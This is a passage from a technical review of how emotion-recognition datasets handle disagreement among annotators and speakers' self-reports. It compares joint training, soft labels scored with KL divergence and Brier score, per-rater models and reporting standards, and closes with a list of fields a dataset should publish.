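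Joint training helped only a little. With standard measurements of the voice and face, the average F1 score rose from 0.500 to 0.513 for the outside raters' labels and stayed at 0.528 for the self-reports. With features that a neural network had learned from more of the recordings, the score rose from 0.533 to 0.548 for the self-reports and hardly changed for the outside raters' labels. Across all turns, the differences between models were statistically significant only for the outside raters' labels, and most of that improvement came from the learned features. But joint training significantly improved the prediction of self-reports when the actor had chosen just one emotion.

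It also made the model more likely to get both labels right or both wrong. This suggests the two predictions became more alike, which helps when the person and the panel agree but not when someone feels one thing and shows another.

There have been few later tests. *Building a Dialogue Corpus Annotated with Expressed and Experienced Emotions* (2022) reports a gain of about one point from joint training, but its "expressed" emotion is that of a message's sender and its "experienced" emotion is that of the receiver. The gain came from pairing the receiver's experienced emotion with the emotion they expressed in the next message. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained their podcast models further on actors' self-reports, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) with the MuSE students' own valence ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.34 for one text model and fell from 0.31 to 0.27 for the other.

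*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) has the largest new collection of separate labels. In the study, 1,101 people supplied 7,200 of their own social-media posts. They labelled both the emotion that an event had caused in them and the emotion that their post about it expressed. Three readers each labelled 1,440 of the posts.

Readers agreed with one another about what the posts expressed (macro F1 of 0.57) more than they agreed with the writers (0.47), and a majority vote of three readers matched the writers' labels only slightly better (0.48). A model trained on the writers' labels for the other 5,760 posts scored 0.51. But Qwen3-VL, a general model without that training, scored 0.49, so training on the writers' labels may have added little. Because the writers also labelled what they had felt, researchers could train one model on felt, intended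 and perceived emotion together.

The main drawback of separate targets is having to collect self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues know of only two audio datasets, MuSE and IEMOCAP, in which speakers rated themselves on scales such as valence. Speakers and observers may also need different answer options. In the helpdesk study by Labat and colleagues, customers sometimes marked that their emotion was not on the list, while the outside annotators never did.

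### Keeping the whole vote

A soft label gives the share of raters who chose each answer. If three of five listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, a majority vote produces "joy", while the soft label is 0.6 for joy, 0.4 for surprise and 0 for everything else.

A model trained on soft labels predicts a probability for each emotion. Researchers can compare these probabilities, q, with the listeners' shares, p, using either of two scores:

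Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = sum of p × ln(p/q)

Brier score = sum of (q − p)²

KL divergence and the Brier score are both 0 for a perfect match, and lower is better. Suppose 60% of listeners chose joy and 40% chose surprise, while a model predicts 0.7 for joy, 0.2 for surprise and 0.1 for neutral. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or −0.092 + 0.277 = 0.185. Neutral adds nothing to it because no listener chose neutral. The Brier score is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.06.

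Another model might predict 0.98 for joy and 0.01 each for surprise and neutral. Its KL divergence is 1.18 and its Brier score is 0.30. Accuracy would count both models as correct, since both give joy the highest probability, but the second model gives a probability of only 0.01 to the answer that two of the five listeners chose.

Giordano and colleagues tested soft labels on Emozionalmente, a dataset of 6,902 acted clips. Each clip has five answers from a pool of 829 listeners. The most common answer matched the emotion the actor was asked to express for 79.1% of clips.

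That figure depends heavily on how many listeners agreed. It was 87% when four listeners agreed, 66% when three did, and 48% when only two did and no other answer got two votes. Another 715 clips had a tie, which Giordano and colleagues broke by choosing whichever emotion came first in a fixed list.

For all 1,792 clips on which the five listeners agreed, they chose the requested emotion. This is surprising, because four of the five agreed on a different emotion for about 250 clips, so one would expect all five to have done so for a few. If the collection leaves out clips that no listener recognised, its match rates would be too high for unselected recordings.

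Giordano and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the output of three existing speech models, which they left unchanged. They trained some classifiers on the requested emotion, some on the listeners' most common answer, and some on all five votes. The test used 1,380 clips from speakers not in the training data. In the table, recall is the share of clips on which the classifier's top choice matched the listeners' most common answer, averaged over the seven emotions.

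| Trained on | Recall | KL divergence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested emotion | 0.739 | 1.667 | 0.272 |
| Listeners' most common answer | 0.731 | 1.223 | 0.236 |
| All five votes | 0.736 | 0.510 | 0.162 |

Training classifiers on all the votes hardly changed which emotion they ranked first, but it brought their probabilities much closer to the listeners' answers. The difference was largest for contested clips. On ties, the KL divergence was 0.67 for classifiers trained on all the votes and 2.12 for those trained on only the most common answer.

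Some of this advantage may come from how Giordano and colleagues selected the classifiers. They kept the most accurate version of each classifier trained on single labels, but the version that best fitted the votes for each one trained on soft labels. Classifiers trained on single labels also tend to be overconfident, which researchers can partly correct after training by making the predicted probabilities less extreme. Comparing soft-label classifiers with single-label classifiers corrected in this way would show how much the votes themselves contribute.

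Omidi and Hansen (2026) found a similar pattern in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*. They used MSP-Podcast 2.0, which has 267,905 clips, each rated by at least five people. Raters chose a main emotion and could add secondary ones. Training on the distribution of these choices, with secondary emotions given a weight of one tenth, cut the KL divergence on the main test set from 1.67 to 0.81 but raised the macro F1 score only from 28.7% to 29.2%. No method scored above about 18% on the clips with the most disagreement.

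Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, returned to the passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Annotators could give each passage several emotions, so the shares of annotators who chose each emotion can add up to more than 1. A model trained on yes-or-no labels had a macro F1 of 0.616, compared with 0.589 for one trained on these shares and 0.607 for one that also used the annotators' ratings of strength. Both soft-label models, the two trained on shares, fitted the annotators' shares better than the yes-or-no model did. These results come from a single run, so the small differences in F1 may not be reliable.

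Soft labels also have uses beyond classification. In EmotionLines, a collection of dialogues with five raters per utterance, the raters disagreed on 72.6% of utterances, and no label had a majority for 14.3%. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) uses all the votes to estimate which emotions follow one another. Anger followed disgust about 1.9 times as often as its overall frequency would predict.

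The main obstacle is that many datasets do not include the votes. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled *VoxEmo*, a benchmark of 35 speech datasets, but could use only five to test soft labels. Researchers can also omit the votes when they reuse someone else's dataset. *VoxEmo* lists Emozionalmente as having only intended-emotion labels, although that dataset has five listeners' answers for every clip.

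When only a single label is available, a model might be used to reconstruct the missing votes. In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) trained several copies of a language model on the same single labels, with different random starting points, and treated each copy as a rater. The copies' majority vote was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for one copy. The gain is useful, but votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 produce the same single label, so the original split cannot be recovered from it. The copies may disagree because the model is uncertain, not because people would.

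Language models are also a doubtful substitute for raters. According to the *VoxEmo* abstract, speech models without task-specific training give answers that align well with human distributions. However, Inoshita and Ueno cite earlier work in which language models usually found the most common label but failed to reproduce the distribution of people's answers.

### Models of individual raters

A soft label records how many people gave each answer but not who they were. If a dataset also identifies each rater by a code, a model can learn to predict each rater's answers.

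Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, predicted the valence and arousal ratings of 1,998 MSP-Podcast annotators separately. Their model processes a clip's sound and words in the same way for everyone, then uses a separate output layer for each annotator's ratings.

Researchers predicted each clip's average rating by averaging a model's predictions for the people who had rated that clip. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between the predicted and actual averages was 0.66 for arousal and 0.65 for valence, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 for a model trained on averages. When they averaged the predictions for all 1,998 annotators instead, the advantage disappeared. The gain therefore came from knowing who had rated each clip, so the average label partly reflects who happened to rate it.

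They also devised an efficient way to predict a new annotator's ratings. They compared some of the person's ratings with the predictions of all 1,998 output layers, then used the layer that matched best to predict the rest. In most cases, performance levelled off after about 15 to 20 ratings from the new annotator.

This method's arousal predictions had an average CCC of 0.37 with each MuSE crowdworker's ratings, against 0.26 for the model of averages. The true average of everyone's ratings reached only 0.35. For valence in two acted datasets, the method did less well than retraining the model of averages on the new data.

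Researchers could try to match speakers' self-reports in the same way, but the MuSE students gave only about ten each, which is fewer than the method seems to need. In addition, all 1,998 candidates are observers, so a student who hides her feelings might not resemble any of them.

Modelling individual raters can also help a researcher who wants only the consensus. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) trained models of individual raters together with a model of the consensus, which improved predictions of majority-vote labels.

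These models need many ratings from each annotator. MSP-Podcast's training data has 12,913 annotators, but Tavernor and Mower Provost kept only 1,998, mostly because they had to drop everyone with fewer than 30 ratings.

### One label with its spread

The easiest option is to keep the single label and publish what users need to interpret it. For a rating scale, users need the mean, the standard deviation, the number of raters and the fusion rule. For categories, they need the winning answer, its share of the vote and the rule for ties. They can then give contested clips less weight in training, or report results separately for clear and contested clips.

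A spread based on five ratings is imprecise. If the ratings are normally distributed, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 35% of the standard deviation itself. The spread also doesn't show who gave an unusual answer. Reporting the spread makes most sense when privacy rules prevent the release of individual ratings.

### Objections to keeping the disagreement

Five votes give a poor estimate of how people in general would answer. If 60% of all listeners would hear joy in a clip and the rest surprise, the share of joy votes in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and surprise gets the majority in 32% of such panels.

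But a majority label from the same five votes is even less accurate. Its expected squared distance from the population's shares, summed over the two emotions, is 0.45, compared with 0.10 for the soft label. The majority label is closer only when nearly everyone would agree. Individually noisy soft labels can still train a good model, because their errors tend to cancel over thousands of clips.

The noise matters more in testing. A model that predicted the exact share of the population that would choose each emotion would still have an expected Brier score of (1 − sum of squared shares)/5 against five votes. For Emozionalmente, this averages about 0.09, calculated from the number of clips at each level of agreement. Much of the 0.162 for classifiers trained on all the votes could therefore be sampling error that no model can remove.

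Soft labels also keep careless answers. If one of five listeners is inattentive, a fifth of the label goes to a random emotion, whereas a majority vote would usually discard that answer. The best remedy is to remove answers that show evidence of carelessness, rather than those that are just unusual. Li and colleagues, for example, discarded answers that ticked both "neutral" and an emotion.

Öhman and Koufakou show how hard this judgement can be. They suspected that the annotator who had left most of the novel blank was not fully engaged with the task, but they treated her blanks as missing answers and kept the labels she did give. Removing all her labels lowered the F1 score slightly, from 0.616 to 0.606 for the model trained on yes-or-no labels. If a dataset includes each person's answers, users who disagree with such a decision can reverse it.

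Many applications need a single decision, such as whether to transfer a caller to a supervisor. Shares can be used to make that decision in a way that accounts for how bad each mistake is. Suppose a company wants to transfer callers who sound angry to most people, and a model gives a 40% probability that a particular caller does. If missing such a caller is three times as bad as an unnecessary transfer, the company should transfer anyone with a probability above 25%, including this caller. A program that used only the most likely label would not transfer them, because the probability is below 50%.

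A distribution of observers' answers still omits the person's own report. If a debater reports terror and all five observers choose "calm", the soft label is 1.0 for calm, which looks like certainty. Adding her report as a sixth vote would give terror a share of only 0.17 and would not show that the vote was hers. Models of individual observers also omit the self-report. Only a separate self-report target adds it without mixing it into the observers' votes, and researchers can use one alongside a soft label for the panel.

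### What a dataset should publish

Giordano and colleagues recommend separate fields for the requested emotion, the vote counts, the number of annotators, the aggregation rule and the quality of the recording, so that users can recalculate the label. Öhman and Koufakou add the make-up of the annotator group, patterns of missing answers and measures of disagreement. With self-reports included, a dataset would need to contain:

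- every rating, with a code for the rater and a field that identifies the source as the person, a conversation partner, an outside observer or an instruction to an actor
- the exact question each rater answered, when they answered it, and what they could see and hear
- different codes for a blank, "no emotion", "unclear" and "not on the list"
- the ratings that the makers excluded, with the reason for each exclusion
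- repeat ratings by the same people, including repeat self-reports, for at least part of the material
- a ready-made label for users who want one, with its spread, fusion rule and tie rule
- test sets that keep the contested clips, as Chou recommends

Most of these items take little extra work, because the makers already have the information when they compute the average. The repeat ratings and self-reports take more, and self-reports can also compromise privacy by revealing how an identifiable person felt during an exam or an argument. Makers can limit that risk by controlling access. Bagdon and colleagues, for example, provide an anonymised version of their dataset on request.
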